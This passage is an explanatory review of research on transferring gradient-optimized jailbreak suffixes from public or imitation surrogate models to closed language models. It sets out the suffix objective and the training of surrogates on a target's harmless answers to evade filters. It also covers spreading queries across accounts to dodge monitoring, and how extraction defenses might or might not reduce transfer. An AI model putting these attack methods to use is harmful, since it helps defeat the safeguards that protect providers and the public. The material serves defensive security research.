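# Can preventing the imitation of closed AI models weaken optimized jailbreaks?

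## How an attack computed on one model reaches another

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also been able to compute them using a model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input alter the output. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Many companies keep the weights of their best models secret and let users reach these closed models only through an app or a programming interface. An attacker can still compute a jailbreak on another model whose weights are available and then try it on the closed one, which sometimes works.

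A second line of research deals with model extraction, also called model stealing or imitation, in which someone queries a closed model and trains another model on its answers. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent this, and researchers have proposed slightly altering the model's answers, limiting the number of queries, or watermarking the text. If jailbreaks computed on a good copy also work well on the original, then measures that make the copy worse might weaken the jailbreaks too. Whether they do depends on several steps that are easily confused.

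### The attacker's position

Security researchers sort attacks by what the attacker can see. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on fragile safety training, defines white-box access as having the model's weights and internal states, and therefore its gradients. It defines black-box access as being able only to send prompts and observe the output, which may be plain text or may also include the probabilities the model gave to its words.

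An attacker with black-box access can repeatedly adjust an input based on the target's replies, without using a second model. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead optimizes the input on a surrogate, a model open to inspection, and then submits the finished input to the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, links a transfer attack's success to how similar the two models are, at least near the boundaries where their decisions change, and to how well the optimized input generalizes beyond the surrogate. One way to measure the similarity is gradient alignment, or how closely the two models' gradients point the same way on the same input. The survey also describes hybrid attacks, which first use the target's answers to improve the surrogate, the step that an imitation defense is meant to disrupt.

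The best-known computed jailbreak is a suffix: a run of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, placed after a request that the model would normally refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, optimized suffixes on public models and reported successes against several commercial chatbots. The objective is

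$$\max_{s}\; P_{\text{sur}}(y \mid x, s) \;=\; \max_{s}\; \prod_{i=1}^{H} P_{\text{sur}}(y_i \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where *x* is the request, *s* is the suffix, *y* is an opening of *H* tokens in which the model agrees to help, and $P_{\text{sur}}$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns. The attacker varies only *s*. Zou and colleagues minimize the negative logarithm of the same probability, which comes to the same thing. They specify only the opening because a model that has begun by agreeing will often carry on and answer.

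Optimizing text is harder than optimizing an image because an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another. The attacker therefore uses the gradient to shortlist promising substitutions, tests those on the surrogate, keeps the best and repeats. Summing the objective over several requests and surrogates favors a suffix that does not depend on the quirks of one request or model.

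The formula has two gaps. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) points out that the compliant opening is only a proxy for success, since a model can agree in its first sentence and then produce nothing useful. The second gap matters more for imitation. Every quantity in the formula comes from the surrogate, so any effect the suffix has on the target is a by-product of the resemblance between the two models.

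### Where the surrogate comes from

The easiest surrogate to prepare is a public model unrelated to the target. Preparing it requires no queries to the target, so the target's owner has no opportunity to alter answers or detect copying. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that jailbreaks optimized on a public model also succeeded against closed commercial models, though unevenly.

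It is hard to guarantee that a public model is unrelated to the target. Vicuna, one of the public models that Zou and colleagues used, had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. An attack computed on Vicuna and used against ChatGPT is therefore partly an attack from an imitation, even though the attacker did not copy ChatGPT.

An attacker can also fine-tune a public model (train it further) on the target's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did this with pairs of open models from different families, so that they could check the results on both models. They collected the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the other model, the surrogate, to reproduce them. To preserve the surrogate's ability to refuse, they mixed in a smaller number of harmful requests, paired with refusals that the surrogate had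 generated before the training. They never trained on the target's replies to harmful requests, so a filter that checks only for harmful questions would have detected nothing unusual.

A surrogate trained without the target's refusals is poorly suited to computing a jailbreak. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), the surrogate was a public model fine-tuned on a medical model's answers. It picked up the medical skill but lost its safety behavior, because the training data didn't show when the target refuses. If the surrogate already complies with a bare request, the objective above is close to its maximum before the search begins, so the gradient carries little information about how to get past a refusal.

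Finally, the attacker can train a copy from scratch using only the target's answers. This has been practical for image classifiers and for translation. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), Wallace, Stern and Song sent ordinary English sentences to commercial translation services, trained their own model on the translations, searched that model for inputs it mistranslated, and found that some of the same inputs misled the services, including Google's. Training a large general-purpose language model from scratch costs too much for almost everyone, so fine-tuning a public model is the realistic form of imitation. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate model stealing, counts the use of pre-trained models as a part of the attacker's knowledge that earlier work had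 overlooked. Using a pre-trained model makes it harder to measure how much the target's answers contributed to a surrogate's success, because some of that success comes from what the public model could already do.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be good in two senses. Accuracy is how often it gives the right answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. For a copy *g* of a target *f*, tested on *N* inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$,

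$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } g(x_i) = y_i}{N}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } g(x_i) = f(x_i)}{N}$$

Accuracy alone does not determine fidelity. If the target and the copy are each right on 90% of inputs, fidelity is 100% when they make the same errors on the same inputs, and 80% when they never err on the same input.

Someone who copies a paid service to get a free replacement wants accuracy, and would prefer a copy without the original's mistakes. An attacker wants fidelity, meaning a copy that reproduces those mistakes, because a jailbreak exploits a mistake in the target. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls these motives theft and reconnaissance, and states that higher fidelity lets more adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) carry over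 from the copy to the original. It adds that such an attacker needs fidelity on altered inputs, which may differ from fidelity on ordinary ones. The two were far apart in the medical copy.

Jagielski and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that an attacker would have a perfect replica even without a defense. Training on a target's answers tends to produce an accurate copy well before a faithful one. They cite a proof that, for certain random networks, the number of examples needed for a faithful copy grows exponentially with the number of layers, under a model of learning that covers most standard methods. This is a worst-case result that may not apply to any particular trained network, but they also ran into limits in experiments.

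Researchers have to choose how to define fidelity for language models. Two long answers are almost never identical word for word, and a model that samples its words at random may answer the same prompt differently each time. Researchers therefore have to compare something coarser, such as whether both models refuse, or something finer, such as the probabilities they give to the next token. A defense that lowers fidelity on one measure may leave it unchanged on another.

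### From a defense to less harm

The argument that imitation defenses protect against jailbreaks has three steps. The defense makes the copy less faithful, a less faithful copy lowers the transfer rate (the share of attacks successful on the copy that also succeed on the target), and a lower transfer rate reduces harm. Wallace, Stern and Song observed the first two steps together in translation. Their defense returned alternative translations chosen to mislead the copy's training. Both the copy's quality and the transfer rate fell, but the service also became somewhat slower and its translations somewhat worse.

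*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on model stealing, separates defenses that prevent copying, or at least make it less effective, from those that only detect it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists output perturbation, watermarking and the detection of anomalous queries among the main families of defenses. Perturbation is meant to degrade the copy. A watermark that leaves the copy intact and identifies it afterwards can help only if the owner then acts on that identification.

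The second link needs a comparison. Some attacks transfer from a surrogate that has never trained on the target's outputs, and no imitation defense can touch those. Call the share that does so the baseline transfer rate, $T_0$. Let $T_c$ be the transfer rate from a copy of the undefended target, and $T_d$ the rate from a copy made while the defense was running. The gain from imitation is $T_c - T_0$, and the share of it that the defense removes is

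$$R = \frac{T_c - T_d}{T_c - T_0}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the attack success rate is 30% for the baseline, 50% for the undefended copy and 35% for the defended copy. The defense has removed 15 of the 20 points that imitation added, so *R* is 75%. But it has stopped only 30% of the attacks that succeeded with the undefended copy, and even a perfect defense would stop no more than 40%. If the defended copy does worse than the baseline, the attacker can use the public model instead, so an *R* above 100% reflects no additional protection. If copying doesn't increase the success rate, *R* is meaningless because there is no gain for the defense to remove.

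*R* is also unreliable when the gain is small. With 100 attacks in each condition and rates near 50%, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points. A study of that size could barely distinguish a gain of 15 points from none, let alone measure what fraction of it a defense removed.

The transfer rate leaves out attacks that failed on the surrogate. *TACS* (2026), a recent paper on suffix optimization, reports success on the source model and average success on the targets separately, and a reader needs both. If a share *a* of attempts succeeds on the surrogate, a share *t* of those transfers, and a share *u* of the remaining attempts still works on the target, then the attack success rate on the target is $at + (1-a)u$. If the surrogate is a copy that has lost its refusals, *a* approaches 1 but *t* does not rise. A researcher could mistake the low transfer rate for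 the effect of a defense, when it would reflect a surrogate that was too easy to break.

As for the third link, an attacker seldom stops after one failure. If an attacker tries five suffixes that succeed or fail independently, cutting each one's chance of working from 50% to 35% lowers the chance that at least one works from 97% to 88%. Real suffixes tend to fail together, so the defender would do somewhat better than this. Harm also depends on what the attacker gets from a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so the attacker may get a worse answer than the model could have given.

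### What counts as a success

All of these rates depend on what counts as a successful reply. Early evaluations usually checked for apologies. For example, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. This rule also counts nonsense and replies that change the subject as successes.

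*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring method matters. It tested eight attacks on three open models and scored the results in several ways. Translating requests into languages with little training data ranked first when replies were searched for refusal phrases, with 96.0% success, and last when another language model judged whether the reply gave specific and convincing help, with 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. The same change in scoring reduced the gradient-optimized suffix's successes less, from 99 out of 150 to 40.

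Souly and colleagues compared automated scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Ranking jailbreak methods by the absence of refusal phrases produced, if anything, the reverse of the human ranking (a rank correlation of −0.394, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their own scorer gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the reply is. The rankings from its two versions had correlations of 0.846 and 0.900 with the human ranking.

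The number of tries matters as much. If one reply succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89, based on the best of 392 replies to each request, while a gradient-optimized suffix scored 0.31, based on a single reply. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on one model, repeated rewording of the request beat a nested-fiction attack by 32 percentage points, but lost to it by 50 when both were limited to five replies. They had also reduced the number of parallel searches for the rewording attack, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change.

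A single paper may count successful jailbreaks in more than one way. Zou and colleagues took one reply from most commercial models but checked eight from Google's PaLM-2, and in their "ensemble" figures they count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Angell and colleagues use two separate scores, each computed over ten replies. They call the average the strength of a jailbreak and the maximum its success.

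The choice of *K* can create or hide a gain from imitation. Suppose a baseline suffix works on 1% of tries and a suffix from a copy works on 5%. The gain is 4 points with one try each, but 39 points with 90 tries, because the success rates climb to 60% and 99%. If the rates start at 5% and 10% instead, both exceed 98% after 90 tries, so the gain nearly disappears, along with any visible benefit from a defense.

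Reported success rates also depend on the judge, which is now usually another language model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn and colleagues compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them not much better than chance on replies to attacks. The sample was hard because it contained only replies that a first automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But those flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in a reported rate. In one of their comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after they corrected for replies wrongly flagged as harmful.

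A judge's errors distort *R* less if they occur at constant rates. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as the true rate times the judge's hit rate, plus (1 minus the true rate) times its false-alarm rate. For a fixed set of attacks and one try each, constant error rates shrink every difference between two measured rates by the same factor, which cancels in a ratio of differences. The factor does not cancel if the judge's error rates vary between conditions. In their worked example, two systems with the same true rate of 50% have measured rates of 46% and 60%, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Output perturbation can cause this problem because it can change the text that the judge reads.

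## Three answers to the question

Few researchers have asked directly whether defenses against imitation weaken jailbreaks. Most have addressed the question only in passing, and they disagree. Some expect the defenses to help. Others think public models already serve attackers well enough. Still others think an owner should protect the target model itself and not worry about the surrogates attackers use in its place.

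### A worse copy makes a worse attack

The optimistic answer comes mainly from people who build defenses against copying. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, want to prevent model theft because it causes commercial loss and because an adversary can use a stolen model to craft adversarial examples, which would endanger safety-critical uses such as malware detection. Zhao and colleagues also list targeted attacks among the uses of extracted models.

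Wallace, Stern and Song went further in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, because they checked what their own defense did to attacks. They concluded that imitation models "considerably enhance" transfer and that the defense "implicitly inhibits" it. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, made a similar claim about text classifiers built on BERT, an early public language model. They credited the success of their attacks to the copy's high fidelity. The argument has four premises:

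1. An attacker who cannot see a closed model's gradients has to compute an optimized attack on a surrogate.
2. Attacks transfer more often from a surrogate trained on the target's answers than from one that never saw them.
3. The advantage comes from fidelity, because a closer copy shares more of the target's mistakes.
4. By altering answers or restricting queries, the owner can make copies less faithful at a cost that honest users will accept.

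Therefore, imitation defenses make optimized attacks on the closed model fail more often.

The conclusion is modest. Wallace, Stern and Song concede that some baseline transfer may remain whatever the defense.

The evidence from He and colleagues for the third premise is weaker than their wording suggests. They compared a gradient-based attack with attacks that don't use gradients, so some of the difference may come from the attack method. They also found that more queries generally improved transfer and attributed this to higher fidelity, but they measured the copy's accuracy instead.

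Papers on extraction often cite evasion attacks as a motive but measure something else. Kariyappa and Qureshi define the defender's goal as minimizing the copy's accuracy while keeping the target's accuracy above a threshold. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare ten defenses for language models, motivated by confidentiality and economic value. They measure the copy's capability and fidelity and whether the owner can detect copying, but not how often attacks transfer from the copy to the target.

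### Public models are good enough

Owners of closed models already hide the weights, and some also withhold confidence scores and watch for odd query patterns. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *PubDef* that these measures are inadequate on their own, because a transfer attack can succeed without the target's weights. They expect transfer from public models to become the most common threat to security-sensitive applications. They have in mind an attacker who doesn't know how to train a network, since anyone can download a public model and run a published attack on it.

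Sitawarin and colleagues studied image classifiers. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) draws the same lesson for language models, partly from the suffixes that Zou and colleagues computed on public models. The case against relying on imitation defenses is then:

1. Attackers usually take the cheapest route that works.
2. The cheapest route is to run a known attack on a public model, with no training and no earlier queries to the target.
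3. Attacks computed this way succeed often enough to be worth trying.
4. An imitation defense acts only on the target's answers, so it cannot make a public model a worse surrogate.

Therefore, imitation defenses leave the likeliest attacks about as successful as before.

The fourth premise has an exception, because some public models learned from the answers of commercial services. Vicuna did, and *DistillGuard* (2026) also lists Alpaca and WizardLM. If those services had spoiled their outputs, the public models might have become worse surrogates too. But an owner would have to do this before anyone trained such a model, because a defense has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

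The first two premises also assume that copying a model costs much more than downloading one. For small classifiers, the difference can be slight. He et al. estimated that the queries for their cheapest copy would cost a few dollars. Fine-tuning a large language model costs more, but a determined attacker may still find it worthwhile.

Sitawarin and colleagues want owners to use all the system-level controls and also train the target to resist attacks from public models. Their method computes attacks on a few public models in advance and teaches the target to classify the altered images correctly. They concede that a well-financed attacker could use the target's answers to train a private surrogate and perhaps get past this defense. Attackers therefore have more reason to copy the target once its owner has blocked the easier attacks from public models. Imitation defenses might add little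 protection to an ordinary target but much more to one that already resists those attacks.

### Guard the target and leave the surrogate alone

Angell and colleagues explain transfer by the similarity between the two models' internal representations, the numbers each model computes from an input on the way to an answer. Jailbreaks transferred more readily between models with similar representations, and training a surrogate on the target's harmless answers increased both the similarity and the transfer. A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, describes the effect on transfer as causal. They also report that jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transfer far more often than those that hide a request in a cipher. They think this is because ordinary language exploits what models have in common, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of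 a particular model.

From this they infer that an owner cannot solve the problem by strengthening the refusals trained into the weights. They recommend external classifiers, separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. An owner can audit and update the classifiers without retraining the main model, and can inspect its finished replies.

*Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) also reports better transfer from a surrogate trained on harmless answers than from an unmodified one. The paper describes repeated probing of the target, with no surrogate at all, as the mainstream black-box approach. Together with Angell and colleagues' results, this gives the following argument:

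1. Jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents text, and similar models share those flaws.
2. Training on a target's harmless answers makes a surrogate more similar to the target, so its jailbreaks transfer better.
3. An owner cannot withhold harmless answers, because they are the product.
4. An attacker without a surrogate can still improve a jailbreak by querying the target repeatedly.
5. A separate check on requests and replies applies however the attacker found the jailbreak.

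Therefore, the owner should put the effort into safeguards around the target and not into making surrogates worse.

Angell and colleagues' argument needs the third premise, although they don't state it. The premise is weaker than it looks because an owner who cannot withhold harmless answers may still be able to alter them. Angell and colleagues showed that unaltered answers improve a surrogate, but did not test whether altered answers would improve it less. Their experiment therefore also supports the optimists' second premise.

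### How much fidelity matters

Most of the disagreement comes from four open questions, all of which researchers could test. One is how much a jailbreak's chance of transferring depends on how closely the copy matches the target model. If a copy gave the same answer as the target to every input, every jailbreak that worked on the copy would work on the target. Real copies don't always match the target, and they may differ from it on the inputs an attacker uses.

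*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models on their outputs and on which parts of the input influence those outputs. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement on outputs, 0.840, but almost none on which parts of the input influenced them. Although this measure of influence differs from gradient alignment, a suffix computed on one model can work on another only if the same tokens push both toward compliance. Agreement on outputs may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a suffix transfers.

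*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two simple networks that compute the same function through different representations, and proves that attacks on the input transfer between them but attacks on the internal representations do not. In its experiments, attacks that altered a language model's internal representations jailbroke that model but failed on others. Differences in representation are a smaller obstacle for suffixes, because suffixes alter the input that both models read.

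In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how far shared training produces shared weaknesses. They gave 150 small models the same safety training and measured how often each jailbreak prompt avoided a refusal. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models were pretrained on the same data with different random seeds, and to 0.779 when the data also differed.

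Someone who fine-tunes a public model cannot repeat the target's pretraining run. If that run determines many of a model's weaknesses, the copy may lack some of the target's weaknesses and keep its own, so preventing imitation would do little to weaken jailbreaks. But the correlation of 0.779 between models with different data is still high, which supports the view that public models are good enough. The prompts in this study were fixed templates, and gradient-optimized suffixes may be more sensitive to differences between models.

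Low accuracy in the copy doesn't guarantee safety either. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a defense for image classifiers, notes that copies built to help craft adversarial examples tend to have low accuracy, because their makers weren't trying to match the target's performance.

A direct test would be to train copies of one target model to several levels of fidelity and run the same attack on each. Those who trust imitation defenses expect transfer to the target to rise steadily with fidelity. The results would count against their view if transfer stayed flat or began to rise only at levels of fidelity that real copies never reach.

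### What a defense costs honest users

Kariyappa and Qureshi claim that a defense can work with little harm to honest users. Their defense gives wrong answers only to queries unlike the target's training data, because they expect copiers who lack suitable data to send many such queries and honest users to send few. That reasoning suits a classifier with one narrow task. It suits a general chatbot less well, because chatbots receive requests of every kind and the surrogates that Angell and colleagues trained learned from ordinary instructions.

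*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, altering the style of answers only for users whom a detector has flagged as malicious. The paper assumes that the owner has a detector and does not examine its accuracy. The low cost claimed in the title therefore depends on accurate detection, because copiers the detector misses get unaltered answers and customers it flags by mistake get altered ones.

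He and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that neither of the two defenses they tried works without hurting the target's own performance. There was a partial exception. When the classifier returned only its chosen label, without probabilities, transfer fell on all four datasets and accuracy did not change, though users lost the confidence scores. A chatbot that returns only text already leaves out the probabilities, so its owner would have to change the text itself to go further.

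According to *DistillGuard*, providers lack a principled way to judge whether the protection from altered outputs justifies the harm to legitimate users. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether one such defense is judged to work depends on the assumed attacker, defined by a query budget, a data budget and a way of using the interface. Watermarks avoid some of this difficulty, but only because they are not meant to prevent imitation, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out.

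Skeptics would have to reconsider if a defense kept transfer low and honest users saw no loss of quality in blind comparisons. The defense would have to work even against an adaptive attacker, who knows about it and rewrites the answers before training or buys more of them. If that attacker could recover the lost transfer with little money or effort, the optimists' fourth premise would fail.

### How high the baseline is

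The argument from public models is strongest where the baseline transfer rate is high. Sitawarin and colleagues tried 264 combinations of public model and attack method against image classifiers. On all three datasets, the best combination reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, which an attack using a copy of the classifier could hardly improve on. This is a worst case for the owner, because it assumes the attacker knows which combination to choose.

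The baseline is lower in language tasks. Wallace, Stern and Song also developed attacks on a model trained on public translations, and these transferred to Google's translator about half as often as attacks developed on their imitation of the translator. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks transferred from an open Qwen model to many other language models. Several open model families were among the most vulnerable, the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the least vulnerable, and Google's Gemini models were in between.

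A low baseline leaves room for imitation to help an attacker, but doesn't show that it does. The target may resist attacks developed on public models because it resists jailbreaks in general, and attacks developed on a copy would then do little better.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher would compare a copy of the closed model with the best available public surrogate, using the same attack on the same closed model. If the copy and the public surrogate worked equally well, even a perfect defense against imitation would not weaken the attack. A large advantage for the copy would count against the view that public models suffice. Using a poor public model would make the gain from imitation look larger than it is.

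### Whether attackers need a surrogate

Attackers can skip the surrogate and search by querying the target, but repeated harmful requests may get them noticed. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* gives this as the reason to search on a local model. A surrogate's value therefore depends partly on how closely the target's owner monitors queries. An attacker can keep probing and has little use for a copy if nobody reacts to failed attempts, but needs a surrogate good enough to produce a working jailbreak almost at once if the owner suspends accounts after a few tries. Those who would leave surrogates alone should welcome better monitoring of the target, yet it could make imitation defenses more useful.

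Suspending accounts has less effect on someone who controls many of them. Kariyappa and Qureshi make this objection to defenses that examine each user's query history. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites an Anthropic report on large copying campaigns that used many accounts and targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. Those campaigns were meant to copy capabilities, but an attacker searching for jailbreaks could also spread queries across many accounts.

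A fair comparison would give two attackers the same number of queries under the same monitoring. One would use them to search for jailbreaks directly, and the other would use them to train a surrogate copy of the model and then test the jailbreaks computed on it. If direct search worked as well, spoiling copies would not protect anyone. If the attack through the copy worked clearly better, the fourth premise of the argument for ignoring surrogates would be wrong.

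The recommendation to use external safeguards needs its own test, in which the attacker has a very faithful copy of the main model and the owner runs a separate classifier. If the classifier stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, the copy's fidelity would hardly matter. But an attacker can also observe which requests the classifier blocks and try to imitate it. If that worked, the owner would then have to protect the classifier from being copied.

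## Does a closer copy make attacks transfer better? Evidence from image and translation models

Studies of image classifiers, which are easy to copy and whose mistakes are easy to recognize, have come closest to measuring how transfer depends on the copy's fidelity. Researchers have tested commercial translation services less thoroughly. A short calculation of what an attacker takes from the surrogate makes both sets of results easier to interpret.

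### What the attacker takes from the surrogate

Let *g* be the gradient of the target's loss on some input, where the loss is a number that rises as the target's answer gets worse. Let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's gradient on the same input. The attacker can compute only $\hat g$, and so changes the input by a step of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\hat g/\lVert \hat g\rVert$. For a short step, the target's loss rises by about

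$$\Delta \ell \;\approx\; \delta \cdot g \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and compared it with an attack that uses the target's own gradient, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the best possible increase that the surrogate delivers, and it is the usual measure of gradient alignment. The other factor, $\lVert g\rVert$, is the target's own sensitivity to small changes, which preventing imitation does nothing to reduce.

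An attack succeeds only if it raises the loss enough to change the target's answer. If the smallest step along the target's gradient that does this has length $\varepsilon^*$, a step along the surrogate's gradient must be about $\varepsilon^*/\cos\theta$ long, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 0.5 doubles the change the attacker must make to the input, and a cosine of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. An attacker who can make large changes may therefore succeed even when the gradients are poorly aligned, as long as the alignment is better than chance. Two random directions in a 784-pixel image typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude.

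The formula is exact only for linear models, but it is a good approximation for short steps or for models with little curvature. Attackers often take many steps and recompute the gradient after each one, so the alignment has to persist along the whole path.

Agreement between the models' outputs doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose that inputs have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_2 = 0$ in all the real data. The target computes the score $x_1 + x_2$ and chooses its label by the sign. The surrogate computes $x_1 - x_2$. On every real input both scores equal $x_1$, so the surrogate's fidelity is 100%. The gradients of the scores are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives

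$$\cos\theta = \frac{1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2} = 0$$

An attacker who starts at (1, 0) and moves to lower the surrogate's score changes the surrogate's label once the step is longer than 0.71. But the step raises $x_2$ by as much as it lowers $x_1$, so the target's score stays at 1 no matter how far the attacker moves.

Suppose instead that the surrogate has the right weights but the wrong constant, and computes $x_1 + x_2 + 3$. It mislabels every real input with $x_1$ between −3 and 0, which is 37.5% of the data if $x_1$ is spread evenly from −4 to 4. Its gradient is still identical to the target's, with a cosine of 1, and a step longer than 0.71 from (1, 0) changes the target's label. But because of the wrong constant, the surrogate keeps its original label until the step reaches 2.83, so an attacker who submits only inputs that have already fooled the surrogate will make a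 much larger change than necessary.

Matching the target's outputs does align the gradients if the match extends beyond the real data. If two models gave the same scores throughout a small region around an input, their gradients there would be equal. A single query at (1, −2) shows that the first surrogate doesn't match the target, which scores −1 there while the surrogate scores 3. Ordinary images resemble the data in this example because, as Jagielski and colleagues note, they tend to lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixel values. Someone who copies a classifier using only ordinary images learns how it responds along that surface, but an attack can also move the input off it.

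### Copies trained on a classifier's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used queries that went beyond ordinary data. They used the online service MetaMind to train a classifier of handwritten digits, and the service gave them only the classifier's labels. To copy the classifier, they started with either 150 standard test images or 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. In each of six rounds, they trained the copy, altered the images in ways that the copy's answer was sensitive to, and asked MetaMind to label the altered images.

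The copy that began with test images was 81.20% accurate, and MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84.24% of the images that the researchers altered using the copy's gradients. The copy that began with drawn digits was only 67.00% accurate, but the success rate was still 78.72%, so a 14-point drop in accuracy lowered the success rate by less than 6 points. Fidelity must have been close to accuracy, since the two can differ only where the target was wrong, and the target was right 94.97% of the time. The alterations were large, up to 30% of a pixel's brightness range, and the calculation above shows that larger alterations need less alignment.

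On traffic signs, attacks built on a copy with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as attacks built on two copies with 71.42% accuracy. Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. But in another experiment, they trained nine copies of one digit classifier, each with a different architecture (arrangement of layers). The copies' accuracy ranged from 68.99% to 82.81%, and the attack's success ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. In the published figures, the correlation between the two is 0.88, or 0.81 without the copy that shared the target's architecture. So few copies give only a rough estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion.

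The choice of queries could also change how well attacks transferred without much effect on the copy's accuracy. When Papernot and colleagues shifted the queries further between rounds, the copy's accuracy changed by no more than 3%, but the attacks' success rate for one size of alteration fell from 22.35% to 10.82%.

In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues studied this effect more systematically. They copied classifiers of digits and traffic signs with about 100,000 queries each, and varied how they generated the queries. They measured each copy's agreement with the target's labels on ordinary test images, using a score that weights rare and common classes equally. They counted an attack as successful only if the target gave a particular wrong label they had chosen in advance.

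| How the copier generated queries | Digits: agreement | Digits: attack success | Signs: agreement | Signs: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, then points between them | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Papernot and colleagues' method | 95.1% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Shifts toward randomly chosen classes | 97.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random color changes | not reported | not reported | 62.5% | 27.5% |

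On digits, attack success rose nearly fourfold while agreement with the target rose by less than 3 points. On traffic signs, the copy that agreed most with the target was a much worse surrogate than the copy with the second-highest agreement. Juuti and colleagues had tuned the color method for agreement and the class-shifting method for transfer. They suggest that color changes made up for differences in contrast between the copier's images and the target's training images. Such changes help a copy label ordinary photographs, but they aren't designed to find the directions in which an image crosses from one class to another. The copy made with random inputs had the best agreement on random digit images, but this barely helped the attack.

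Juuti and colleagues also compared targets that returned only a label with targets that returned a probability for every class. With 50 real images per class and no generated ones, the probabilities raised attack success from 16% to 20% on digits and from 25% to 35% on signs, although agreement rose by at most 3 points. This fits the linear example, since a label shows only which side of a boundary an input is on, while a probability also indicates how steeply the target's answer is changing nearby.

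These differences appeared only under the demanding test. When any wrong label counted as a success, attacks developed on a copy trained on just five images per class succeeded against the traffic-sign classifier 91% of the time, although the copy's agreement with the classifier was only about 18%. These attacks also made large changes to the images, up to a quarter of the brightness range. A defense that reduced agreement from 47% to 18% would have looked impressive but hardly affected this attack.

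In another experiment on digits, Juuti and colleagues paired targets and copies of five different depths. In 19 of the 20 pairs with mismatched architectures, attacks succeeded less often than when the copy's architecture matched the target's, and in 11 of them the success rate fell by more than half. Copies more complex than the target usually reproduced its labels at least as well as matching copies did, but their attacks tended to transfer less often.

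### Near-perfect copies

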